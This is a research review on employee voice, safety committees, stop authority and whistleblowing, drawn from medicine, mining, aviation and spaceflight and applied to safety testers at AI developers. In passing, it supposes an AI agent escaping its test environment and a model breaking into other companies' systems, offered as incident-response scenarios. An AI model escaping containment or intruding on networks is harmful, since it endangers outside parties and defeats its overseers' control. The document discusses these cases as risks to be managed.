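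Researchers at AI developers probably have active jobs, which combine heavy demands with considerable freedom over methods. *Job Strain, Job Insecurity, and Incident Cardiovascular Disease* followed 22,086 women in the United States for ten years. After adjustment for education and income, women in active jobs had a 38% higher risk of cardiovascular disease than women in low-strain jobs, the same increase as for women in high-strain jobs. This counts against the buffer account, which predicts that people in active jobs should be fairly safe. This single study covered only women, with an average age of 57, but it gives a developer little reason to think that autonomy makes up for overwork.

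### What happened when employers gave staff more say

Intervention studies offer better evidence on whether participation improves health, because researchers measure what happens after an employer makes a change. *The psychosocial and health effects of workplace reorganisation* (Egan, Bambra and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 18 studies of changes meant to give employees a greater part in decisions. Twelve had a comparison group, but none assigned people at random. Eight of the twelve found some improvement in health, most often in mental health, and none found a deterioration.

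Six of the controlled studies tested participation by itself, without adding stress training, new equipment or job cuts.

| Workplace and number of staff | What staff received | What improved | What did not clearly improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government office, 53 | A committee of volunteers that proposed changes | Sense of control, mental health, sickness absence | Physical health, job satisfaction |
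| Two American public health agencies, 77 | Committees of managers and elected staff | Openness of group discussions | Control, depression, sleep |
| American hospital, 99 nurses | Committees with power over personnel, schedules, training and some budgeting | Nothing measured | Absence, satisfaction |
| Canadian hospital, 613 | Fortnightly groups that looked for causes of stress | Demands, support from colleagues, work-related burnout | Control, distress, sleep; support from supervisors fell |
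| American shops, 1,463 | Teams that worked on schedules, conflicts and communication | Support, general health, job stress | Communication, safety climate |
| British police, 62 | More flexible working hours | Mental health, satisfaction with the rota | Workload, control over pace, physical health |

Four of these six studies found better health, but staff also reported more control in only one of the four, the British government office. In the Canadian hospital, burnout fell as demands fell, while control stayed about the same. Participation may therefore have helped mainly because staff identified problems that managers then fixed. But across all 18 studies, seven of the eight that found more control or participation also found better health, so control may have mattered too.

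The nurses with power over personnel and budgets had the most authority of any group in the table, but their committees had no measurable effect. Power struggles hindered one of the four committees. Many of the nurses preferred the hospital's traditional hierarchy, and more formal authority does not necessarily make work healthier for people who don't want it.

The results from the British government office are large but uncertain. On a scale where higher scores mean worse mental health, the average fell from 57.6 to 52.3 among staff with the committee and rose from 53.2 to 59.0 among the others. Staff were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with the committee started out with worse scores, so part of the change may just be scores drifting back towards the average.

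Egan and colleagues also warn that many of the studies gave little evidence that employers had carried out the changes in full, or at all. Participation did not clearly protect staff from the effects of job cuts. Five studies took place during job cuts, and staff health got worse in two of them, although neither had a comparison group. *Organizational Downsizing and Depressive Symptoms in the European Recession*, a survey of four European countries, found that employees who had some influence over job cuts were not significantly less likely to have depressive symptoms. The survey covered only one point in time, so it could have missed a later benefit.

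Aust, Møller and colleagues (2023), in *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment*, summarised 52 reviews covering 957 studies. They found strong evidence that more influence over working hours improves the balance between work and private life, but the effects on health were less consistent. They found moderate evidence, from 51 studies, 27 of them with a control group, that influence over tasks or the organisation of work can improve health. That rating is based on four reviews, including the one by Egan and colleagues, so the two sources share some evidence. The evidence on retention was weak or inconclusive.

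Changes that employers made to improve staff wellbeing were more likely to help than changes made for economic reasons, which tended to harm health. A developer that gave teams more autonomy to release models sooner might therefore see none of the health benefits. The motive probably matters because employers who want to save money often ask fewer people to do more work.

Randomised evidence is scarce because, as Burdorf (2023) explains in *How to improve intervention research on the psychosocial work environment?*, a randomised trial of a workplace change is much harder to run than one of a health app. Some trials have randomised whole workplaces or teams, but *Effects of participatory organizational interventions on mental health and work performance*, a plan for a new meta-analysis, notes that few reviews have brought them together.

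### A channel for voice and its effect on quitting

Two randomised trials at Shahi Exports, a large Indian clothing manufacturer, tested a weaker form of participation than a share in decisions. Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022), in *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*, studied 1,871 workers around the time of the 2016 annual pay rise. On average, the workers had expected a rise of about 23 dollars a month but got about 6. The researchers then randomly chose roughly half of them for a confidential survey about how satisfied they were with their pay, supervisor and working conditions.

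Workers selected for the survey were 20% less likely to quit over the next five months, about the same effect as a $30 monthly raise. The effect was concentrated among workers who had been most disappointed by their pay rise, and was not significant among those whose pay rise had met their expectations.

Managers did not see the results until the study was over, so they could not have changed anything in response. The workers may still have expected improvements, or may have appreciated that the company asked. The evidence is weaker because the researchers had not registered an analysis plan beforehand, and because the overall effect was smaller and no longer significant when they left out individual characteristics such as length of service. The finding about disappointed workers held up in both analyses.

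Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues (2021), in *Sotto Voce*, tested a more permanent channel with 7,046 workers at two of the company's factories near Delhi. Workers could send anonymous text messages to the personnel department, and a randomly chosen half received training and reminders. Only about 5% of the trained workers used the system. Trained workers were 6% to 10% less likely to quit, a difference that was at best weakly significant, and their absence was about 5% lower. The researchers suggest that people value knowing they could complain even if they never do.

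But the trained workers were no more satisfied with their jobs or their lives, and no less distressed. Few workers without training showed severe distress, so the trial had little room to find an improvement. Even so, a company could keep more of its staff without making them feel any better, so an AI developer that sets up a reporting channel should not treat low turnover as proof that its staff are well. Grievances about safety also differ from those about pay, because a tester who stays after losing an argument about a release may believe that other people will be harmed, while a seamstress who stays after complaining about her wages has accepted a loss to herself.

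### More work and conflicting roles

Taking part in decisions takes time, and the decisions may create more work. In a Japanese factory that Egan and colleagues describe, a committee of supervisors, medical staff and personnel staff planned ways to reduce stress. Its programme included more teamwork and overtime. Over two years, the share of workers who reported having too much work rose from 26% to 43%, while it barely changed in the comparison group. Depression scores among men still improved despite the extra work.

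Role conflict arises when people cannot meet all the demands placed on them. An engineer on a safety panel might have to complete a careful review for the panel on the same day that her own team needs a finished product from her. Participation can also reduce such conflicts by bringing them into the open. In *Participation in Decision Making as a Strategy for Reducing Job-Related Strain*, Jackson (1983) randomly assigned units of a hospital outpatient department to hold more frequent staff meetings. After six months, staff in those units felt that they had more influence and reported less role conflict and less uncertainty about their duties. The meetings dealt with the unit's own work, so the result applies more to a testing team's weekly meeting than to a seat on a company-wide panel.

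Meetings between people of very different rank may go less well. In another study in the same review, a Swedish hospital introduced meetings between clerical and professional staff while cutting jobs. Six secretaries told interviewers that they had too much work, had lost control and felt inferior when dealing with senior staff. The job cuts may explain most of this, but a junior tester who joins a panel of executives could have a similar experience.

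### Being heard and being treated fairly

Participation may benefit staff because it changes decisions or because it makes the process seem fair. *A Longitudinal Study of the Predictors of Perceived Procedural Justice* defines procedural justice as the fairness of the processes used to make decisions, as distinct from the fairness of the outcomes. Relational justice is how respectfully and honestly superiors treat people. An employee can gain influence through an unfair process, for example by lobbying the chief executive in private, and a fair process can still leave an employee with no influence.

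Perceived unfairness at work predicts poor mental health. *Work-related psychosocial risk factors for stress-related mental disorders* pooled five cohort studies and found that people who saw little procedural justice at work had 1.73 times the odds of developing a stress-related disorder. If 4% of employees who considered procedures fair developed one, about 6.7% of those who considered them unfair would. The odds ratio for low relational justice was 1.55, the same as for high job demands.

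Someone who is becoming depressed may start to see the same manager as less fair. *Effects of procedural justice on prospective antidepressant medication prescription* partly avoids this problem by using Swedish prescription records instead of asking people about their health. Workers whose view of their employer's fairness worsened were more likely to receive antidepressants later. But the study still relied on workers' own opinions of fairness, which early depression could have affected.

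It is hard to separate influence from fairness in surveys because employees with more say usually also find the process fairer. An experiment can separate them by asking for people's views after the decision is made. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set students a work goal. Some could give their opinion before the decision, some only after it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand, when they might still influence the goal, found the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards knew they could not change the goal, but still found the procedure fairer than did those who had no chance to speak.

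Training can also improve how managers treat staff without giving staff a say in decisions. Greenberg (2006), in *Losing Sleep Over Organizational Injustice*, studied 467 nurses at four hospitals, two of which had cut nurses' pay by changing their pay systems. At one of these two hospitals and one of the other two, supervisors took training in treating staff with respect and explaining decisions well. Nurses who lost pay slept worse, but much less so if their supervisors had taken the training, and the difference lasted at least six months. Because the study covered only four hospitals, some other difference between them could have affected the result.

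Most of the studies that Egan and colleagues reviewed could not separate the effect of influence from that of fair treatment, because the same committee gave staff more influence, more attention and more explanation at once. To compare the two effects directly, an employer would need to vary influence and fair treatment independently. It could randomly assign review groups to make binding recommendations or only advise managers, and separately randomize whether each group receives a full explanation of the outcome or a brief notice.

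Consultation can also backfire. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), Folger and colleagues studied people who received an unfairly low payment. Those who had a chance to give an opinion beforehand could be less satisfied than those who had no say if they learned that a peer also thought the payment unfair. Testers at an AI developer talk to each other, so a chief executive who asks for their views and then overrules them without explanation may leave the whole team feeling deceived. The students in the experiment by Lind and colleagues were happy to be heard even when it was too late to affect the decision, but they had little at stake and nobody to discuss it with.

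### Responsibility without authority

A tester may feel responsible for how a model affects the public but have no power to stop its release. Apart from interviews with AI safety staff, the closest evidence comes from nursing. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term moral distress in *Nursing Practice: The Ethical Issues* (1984) for what nurses feel when they know the right thing to do but institutional constraints make it nearly impossible. A typical case is a nurse who must carry out a doctor's order for aggressive treatment that she believes only prolongs a dying patient's suffering.

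Hamric and Blackhall surveyed nurses and doctors on the same wards for *Nurse-Physician Perspectives on the Care of Dying Patients in Intensive Care Units* (2007). The nurses reported more moral distress, less collaboration and a worse ethical climate than the doctors did. This fits the idea that lacking authority adds to distress, since doctors give the orders that nurses carry out. But nurses also spend more hours at the bedside, so they see more of the suffering, and a survey cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of their lack of authority. Doctors reported moral distress too, so having the power to decide does not remove it.

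In Karasek's model, responsibility without authority combines high demands with little control. The model does not include the belief that someone else is being harmed, which is central to moral distress. A tester with complete freedom over methods and hours could still experience that distress. Fair treatment may also help only partly, because a dangerous release is still dangerous when managers explain it respectfully.

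A developer could respond by giving testers more authority, such as the right to order another round of tests, or by making it clearer who is responsible. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership accepts the risk that remains after safeguards. A written record that leadership did so against the testers' advice would help protect the testers from blame if the release went wrong. It would probably be less help to a tester who still expects the model to hurt people.

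## Safety decisions in aviation, medicine, mining and other hazardous work

Factories, mines and hospitals have recorded injuries and deaths for decades, and researchers have used these records to compare workplaces where staff have more or less say over safety. Very few of these researchers chose at random which workplaces would give staff more say. Disasters such as the loss of a spacecraft are too rare to compare this way, and experiments on participation have not measured them either, so the evidence on them comes mainly from investigations of what went wrong.

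### Joint safety committees in British factories

In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) used a 1990 national survey to compare 432 British manufacturing plants. In some plants management handled safety alone, while others had a workers' representative or a joint committee of managers and employees. After adjusting for size, industry, region and workforce, they estimated 10.6 serious injuries per 1,000 employees where management acted alone, and less than half that where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee.

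British safety regulators quoted the result to support worker involvement, and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, also cites the study in *The Union Effect*. But *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2004) repeated the analysis on the same survey, and most of the difference disappeared.

| Who handled safety in the plant | Injuries per 1,000 employees (Reilly and colleagues) | Injuries per 1,000 employees (Nichols and colleagues) |
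|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions chose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety committee, unions chose some employee members | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions chose no employee members | 5.7 | 4.1 |

In the second analysis, none of these committees had a significantly lower injury rate than management alone. The original model used 42 variables for 432 plants, and some categories had very few plants, so small differences in how the researchers sorted the plants could change the results. Even in the original analysis, committees without union-chosen members did almost as well as those with only union-chosen members, so there was little evidence that unions made the difference.

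The direction of causation is also unclear, because a plant may set up a committee in response to a high number of injuries, which would make committees look dangerous. *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain* (Litwin, 2000) found that unions tend to organise in accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there, though Nichols and colleagues criticise its statistics as unconventional. When Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for reverse causation using a 1998 survey, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 employees in plants with joint arrangements and 36 in other plants. Without the correction, the difference was under one injury per 1,000. The correction relied on pay, which may itself be related to how dangerous a job is.

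Nichols and colleagues conclude only that employers should not leave safety to management alone. The evidence seems to support no stronger conclusion, and this one does not help an AI developer decide who should sit on a safety committee. Nichols and colleagues want later studies to record whether a committee has money to spend and whether managers negotiate with it, because researchers can infer little about a committee's influence from its existence.

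### Unions and deaths in coal mines

Union safety committees at some American coal mines have more power than typical safety committees. Under an agreement between the United Mine Workers of America and a group of coal companies, they can shut down a hazardous section of a mine in extreme cases. Committee members also carry out their own inspections and accompany government inspectors.

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) studied 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, of which 355 had a union for at least part of that time. After adjusting for differences such as size, age and productivity, it found that unionisation was associated with 29% to 83% fewer deaths and 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations. But union mines reported about 35% more injuries of other kinds, many of which are harder to verify.

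Morantz attributes this contrast to differences in reporting. Deaths are hard to hide, but miners who fear reprisals may not report a sore back. Someone who counted all reported injuries would have concluded that union mines were more dangerous, as several earlier studies did.

The main threat to Morantz's conclusion is that union mines may be safer for other reasons. She had no data on the experience or pay of the miners at each mine. Only about 6% of mines gained or lost a union, often during a major disruption such as a change of owner, so she could not learn much from comparing those mines before and after. Most researchers expect dangerous mines to be more likely to unionise, which would hide some of a union's benefit. But companies that neglect safety may also be better at keeping unions out, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

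The association was clearest in larger mines, and the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant after 2004. Even if unions did save lives, the study cannot separate the effect of their power to shut down a section from the effects of their inspections and training. Miners also have a strong personal reason to use that power because their own lives are at risk, whereas an AI tester who stops a release mostly protects strangers.

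### Why better teams may report more errors

Amy Edmondson, best known for her work on psychological safety, found a similar reporting problem in hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Units with better leadership and working relationships had more detected errors, although Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then visited the units and found that nurses talked openly about mistakes in some and feared punishment in others. The more open units tended to have higher rates of detected errors.

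Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. This is plausible, but nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made, and eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as sicker patients in the units that reported more errors.

Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with greater psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and teams that did these things performed better, including when rated by people outside the team. Success may also make people feel safer, so the study does not show that psychological safety caused the better performance.

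If one AI developer records 40 safety incidents in a year and another records four, the first may have more dangerous models or staff who report more honestly. Incidents that are hard to hide, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, allow a fairer comparison, but they are much rarer. A developer that rewarded managers for low incident counts would give staff a reason to stop reporting.

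### Team training in operating theatres

The closest thing to a large test of whether encouraging people to speak up saves lives comes from surgery. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, closed operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other when they noticed a risk, and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. The trainers then coached them by telephone for a year.

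*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received medical team training with 34 that had not yet received it, using data on 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. Each additional three months of the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

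But the hospitals' readiness and schedules partly determined when they received the training, so the order was not random. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate. After adjustment for patients' risk, their rate fell from 17 to 14 deaths per 1,000 operations, while the others' fell from 15 to 14. Some of the trained hospitals' greater improvement may therefore have been a return to normal after a bad year. Deaths fell about two and a half times as much in the trained hospitals as in the others, but only about one and a half times as much when the researchers matched hospitals with similar starting points.

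A French trial that randomly assigned hospitals to team training or no training shows why a comparison group matters. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* (Lentz, De Lind Van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2022) reports that major complications and other adverse events fell from 8.8% to 5.5% of patients in the 16 hospitals with the training, but also fell from 7.9% to 5.4% in the 15 hospitals without it. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in deaths, though the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

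Improvements may also fade. In another programme that Lentz and colleagues reviewed, deaths fell from 2.7% to 1.0% of patients after nine months, but had risen to 1.5% a year later, after support had ended. That study had no comparison group, so the training may not explain either change.

Part of the training could be simple for an AI developer to copy. In the study *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, surgeons paused for 30 to 90 seconds during an operation to explain the situation, the next steps and possible problems, then asked the team for questions or concerns. Team members felt better informed and more confident about speaking up. A stronger test is needed to establish whether such pauses save lives. *StOP? II trial* (Keller, Tschan and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for one that randomises groups of surgical staff.

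### Hierarchy on Himalayan expeditions

In the surgical studies, safety and success were almost the same, because an operation that kills the patient has failed. They are easier to separate in climbing, where an expedition can reach the summit even if a member dies.

In *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams*, Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) first asked expert climbers from 27 countries what they would expect from a team with a hierarchical culture. The climbers expected better coordination, but less psychological safety and information sharing. The researchers then compared a century of Himalayan expeditions by how strongly people in the climbers' home countries accepted hierarchy. INSEAD, a business school, puts the sample at 5,104 expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries.

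Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, and more of their climbers died. Both associations remained after the researchers adjusted for conditions on the mountain, attitudes to risk, and other characteristics of the expeditions and countries.

Their explanation is that a leader whom everyone obeys can keep a large group moving to a plan, but a junior climber who notices a storm or a sick colleague may say nothing. The pattern did not appear in solo climbs, as it should have if climbers from hierarchical countries were simply bolder or better trained. Solo climbers are unusual, though, so comparing them may not show every national difference that matters in teams.

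Another reason for caution is that the researchers knew each country's values but not how each team made its decisions. Some leaders from hierarchical countries may have consulted their climbers constantly. Climbers who go higher also spend longer in danger, so anything that gets more people to the top could increase deaths even if everyone spoke freely.

The study still gives AI developers a reason to measure safety separately from output, since a strict chain of command could speed up releases while keeping testers from reporting dangers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Hierarchy Can Help Teams Scale New Heights*, Anicich recommends preserving the coordination benefits of hierarchy while encouraging input from people at every level. The advice is sensible, but the study did not compare teams that did both with teams that did only one.

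### How stop authority works and how often workers use it

When a worker at Toyota pulls the cord to report a problem, a signal calls a team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work station. A worker can therefore ask for help without causing much disruption. The Harvard Business School case *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (Mishina, 1992) reported that each worker at the company's Kentucky plant pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

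In a launch poll, held shortly before a rocket launch, the people responsible for the rocket's systems must each answer "go" or "no-go". Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a single "no-go" holds the launch, and the person who gives it doesn't have to persuade anyone first. The poll also makes it harder for a worried engineer to stay silent, because everyone polled has to answer. But people who are not polled have no say, and a person who answers can pass on only what colleagues have told them.

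Comparable figures on how often workers stop dangerous work are hard to find, and low figures could mean either that the work is safe or that workers are afraid to stop it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had the authority to stop unsafe work. In April 2010 the crew carried on after misreading a test that showed the well was not sealed, and the explosion that followed killed 11 people. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% of respondents thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that investigated the disaster.

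Besides overcoming fear, workers have to recognise danger before they can use their authority to stop work. Toyota's workers get daily practice with small, visible faults that a leader can usually fix within a minute. A tester's doubts about an AI model may take weeks to settle, whereas OpenAI's rule for research calls for a pause after 30 minutes.

### Moving decisions to the person with the expertise

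In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. The main examples were American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior. The navy did not punish sailors who stopped operations by mistake. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes how authority changed with the pace of work. People followed rank in quiet periods, but when operations became intense, those with the relevant skill made the decisions, and officers might defer to people well below them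 in rank.

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no organisation could safely manage certain technologies. Complex failures require people on the spot to improvise, while failures that spread fast require strict central control, and he thought an organisation could not do both. The Berkeley research suggests that an organisation can do both by switching between them. An AI developer could similarly let a security engineer direct the response when an agent escapes its test environment, then return control to senior managers, who would decide whether to restart the research.

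The main objection is that the researchers chose these organisations for their success. To show that moving decisions to experts prevents accidents, they would also have needed to study organisations with many accidents and find that decisions there did not move to experts. Perhaps decisions moved in those organisations too, and something else made carriers reliable, such as constant training or a generous budget.

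A good record may also be partly luck. The American military had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) Scott Sagan found a series of close calls, and found that the organisations involved had sometimes failed to learn from them because they wanted to protect their reputation. AI developers have much shorter records, which are even weaker evidence of whether their procedures work.

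Carrier crews know who the expert is because they have rehearsed the same operations thousands of times. The expert may be harder to identify when a new AI model does something unexpected, because several people may claim to understand it and perhaps none of them does.

### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints too stiff to hold back hot gas. Thiokol recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which a shuttle had flown.

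On a conference call, NASA managers disputed the Thiokol engineers' objections to launching Challenger, and Thiokol asked for a break to reconsider. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch without giving the engineers who had objected a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

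Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch through a formal channel. A NASA official said on the call that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto. But the company's managers held it, and they had an important customer to please. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster (1986) found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' initial objection. Managers had already removed it from the official recommendation, so it did not come up in the launch poll.

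The default had also changed, and according to one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, NASA in effect expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe. They could not, partly because the discussion of earlier flights focused on those with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission looked at all the flights and found a much clearer pattern. Seals had heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

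Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argues that engineers and managers gradually came to treat damage to the seals as acceptable because earlier flights had survived it, and that managers did not knowingly break the rules. She calls this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. If she is right, giving the engineers a vote on the evening before the launch might have saved the crew, but it would not have corrected the standards that both groups had relaxed over several years. Staff at an AI developer could make the same mistake if they stopped asking for explanations of unexplained test results because several earlier models with such results had turned out to be harmless.

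### Boeing's delegated certification work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new American aircraft, delegates much of the detailed work to employees of the manufacturers. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. The FAA delegates partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, which is Aghion and Tirole's reason for delegating.

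Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and this software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House of Representatives transport committee, 2020) found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. A Boeing test pilot had also taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this result but did not report it to the regulator.

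The committee also cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. On other safety questions, FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing disagreed with them.

The case shows that legal authority may not protect someone from pressure when their employer controls their career. Outside evaluators inside an AI company would face less of this pressure if the company could not choose, pay or replace them. The case does not show that delegation usually fails. Commercial flying became extremely safe while regulators relied on manufacturers' employees, and a regulator without those employees' expertise might have missed more.

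### How far these findings apply to AI models

At AI developers, as at these organisations, specialists know more than the people who approve their work, deadlines create pressure, and warnings can weaken as managers pass them up. Warnings weakened in this way at Boeing and Thiokol even though both had highly skilled staff and written procedures. The causes are not specific to aircraft or rockets, so the same could easily happen at an AI developer.

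The size of any benefit in these industries is much harder to apply to AI developers. Neily and colleagues could compare deaths across 108 hospitals, and Morantz had records of 353 deaths in mines. AI developers have had few serious accidents that outsiders could count, so a developer that gave its testers the power to stop a release could not tell from its own accident record whether the change had helped.

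People in established industries also agree more about what counts as danger than people in AI do. Surgeons may argue about why a patient died, but the death is an established fact. AI testers can disagree about whether the danger exists at all, for example whether a model that failed to break into a network would have succeeded with better tools. This uncertainty makes it easier for managers to dismiss a tester's concern as opinion, and it also makes a cautious tester more likely to be wrong.

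The hazards also change with each AI model. A surgical team can use much the same checklist for years, but a new model may have abilities that the last tests did not cover. Checklists of known dangers therefore seem less useful for AI than routines that get people to raise unfamiliar ones, such as having the person in charge pause to ask each tester what the tests might have missed.

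## Interviews and surveys of people who work on AI safety and ethics

Asking testers what the tests might have missed helps only if they answer frankly. Very little published research shows whether staff at the leading AI developers feel able to do so. Most interview studies cover people who work on AI ethics at technology companies in general. The evidence on the leading developers consists of the companies' own descriptions of their reporting channels, some good journalism and a few weak surveys. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey of how much influence these developers' staff think they have over releases.

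### Reporting channels and fear of speaking up

The most promising attempt to survey AI developers' employees about raising concerns comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that developed its survey with Coventry University. AIWI asks employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI about barriers to speaking up, how their employer evaluates concerns, and which channels exist for disclosing them. It plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results yet.

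AIWI promises anonymity and does not track IP addresses, so it cannot simply check where respondents work. It relies partly on how it recruits them and partly on questions about trivial details that only an insider could answer. Stricter checks would make the data more trustworthy but might deter the people with the most to lose.

OpenAI and xAI answered questions about their whistleblowing policies for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), but Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, declined to.

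| Question | OpenAI's answer | xAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No |
| Can investigators act without management's approval? | Yes, even when a report concerns senior managers | No |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | No |
| Whom does the policy protect from retaliation? | Current employees and contractors | Current employees |
| Does it explicitly cover violations of the safety framework? | Yes | No |
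| Are there deadlines for handling a report? | No | No |

According to these answers, an xAI employee who suspected a senior manager of hiding a test result would need management to approve an investigation. The answers date from July 2025 and come from the companies, so they don't show whether employees know the rules or trust them.

Ratings based on published documents have the same limitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture because the framework mentions a policy for raising concerns but does not guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that this policy offers both. The low score may therefore reflect which document the researchers rated more than what it is like to work at OpenAI.

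Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objects that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. OpenAI says that staff can also report to the board or an outside party, which may reduce the conflict of interest if staff know about these options. But most staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and dismissal could cost them large future payouts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) adds that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation.

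*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a much-quoted finding from a survey by Movchan Agency that 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity. The 82% figure is less informative than it looks because the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it includes anyone who kept quiet about a chatbot's minor factual errors. "AI workers" may also include many people who have never worked on a frontier model.

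Journalists have found that staff at the leading developers often discuss their fears with each other. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, a colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". A New York Times article, reprinted in The Irish Times, drew on accounts from a dozen employees of several companies, six of whom said that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development. Talking in a private chat is not yet voice, because perhaps nobody in the chat can act on the concern. The article also cannot show whether the executives would have listened earlier.

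### Earlier interviews with ethics staff and engineers

Researchers began to study ethics staff at technology companies several years before most developers had safety frameworks. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed what they called ethics owners, the people in Silicon Valley responsible for handling ethical problems across their companies. Ethics owners could introduce reviews and training, but they generally had to persuade the product teams, which decided what to build. They also had to work within beliefs that the industry's critics were attacking, such as that technology can solve most social problems and that the market shows which products are good. These beliefs made it easier to argue for improving a product than for not building it. The study concentrated on these pressures and revealed less about the strain the job put on the people who did it.

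Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Their employers mostly acted on ethical problems only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and it was often unclear who was accountable. The practitioners could point out a problem but rarely had the right to delay a product over it. Some got ethical checks built into product development, often by tying them to goals the company already had. The main drawback for them was extra work that performance reviews did not reward.

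*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics. Launch dates took priority over their concerns, and ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge success. The interviewees had no authority over launches, so they depended on product teams that were willing to listen, and frequent reorganisations broke up their relationships with those teams. Anyone who raised an ethical issue therefore took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

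Engineers who build the products have more bargaining power than ethics staff, but Widder and colleagues (2023) found that it was often not enough to resolve their concerns. For *It's about Power*, they surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, including people outside AI and outside large technology companies. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. They could raise a concern, refuse a task or leave, and they sometimes got a narrow problem fixed, but they had little power over what the company sold or to whom. Objecting was riskier for those who depended on their employer for a visa or could not afford to lose their income.

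Most participants in these four studies could raise concerns or were consulted, and few could block anything. The studies therefore describe the frustrations of people without authority, but they can't show that a veto would have led to better decisions or fewer regrets. They also mostly concern fairness, privacy and the uses of technology. A tester who reports that a model can break into networks may be listened to sooner, because the developer's own framework already classifies that ability as dangerous.

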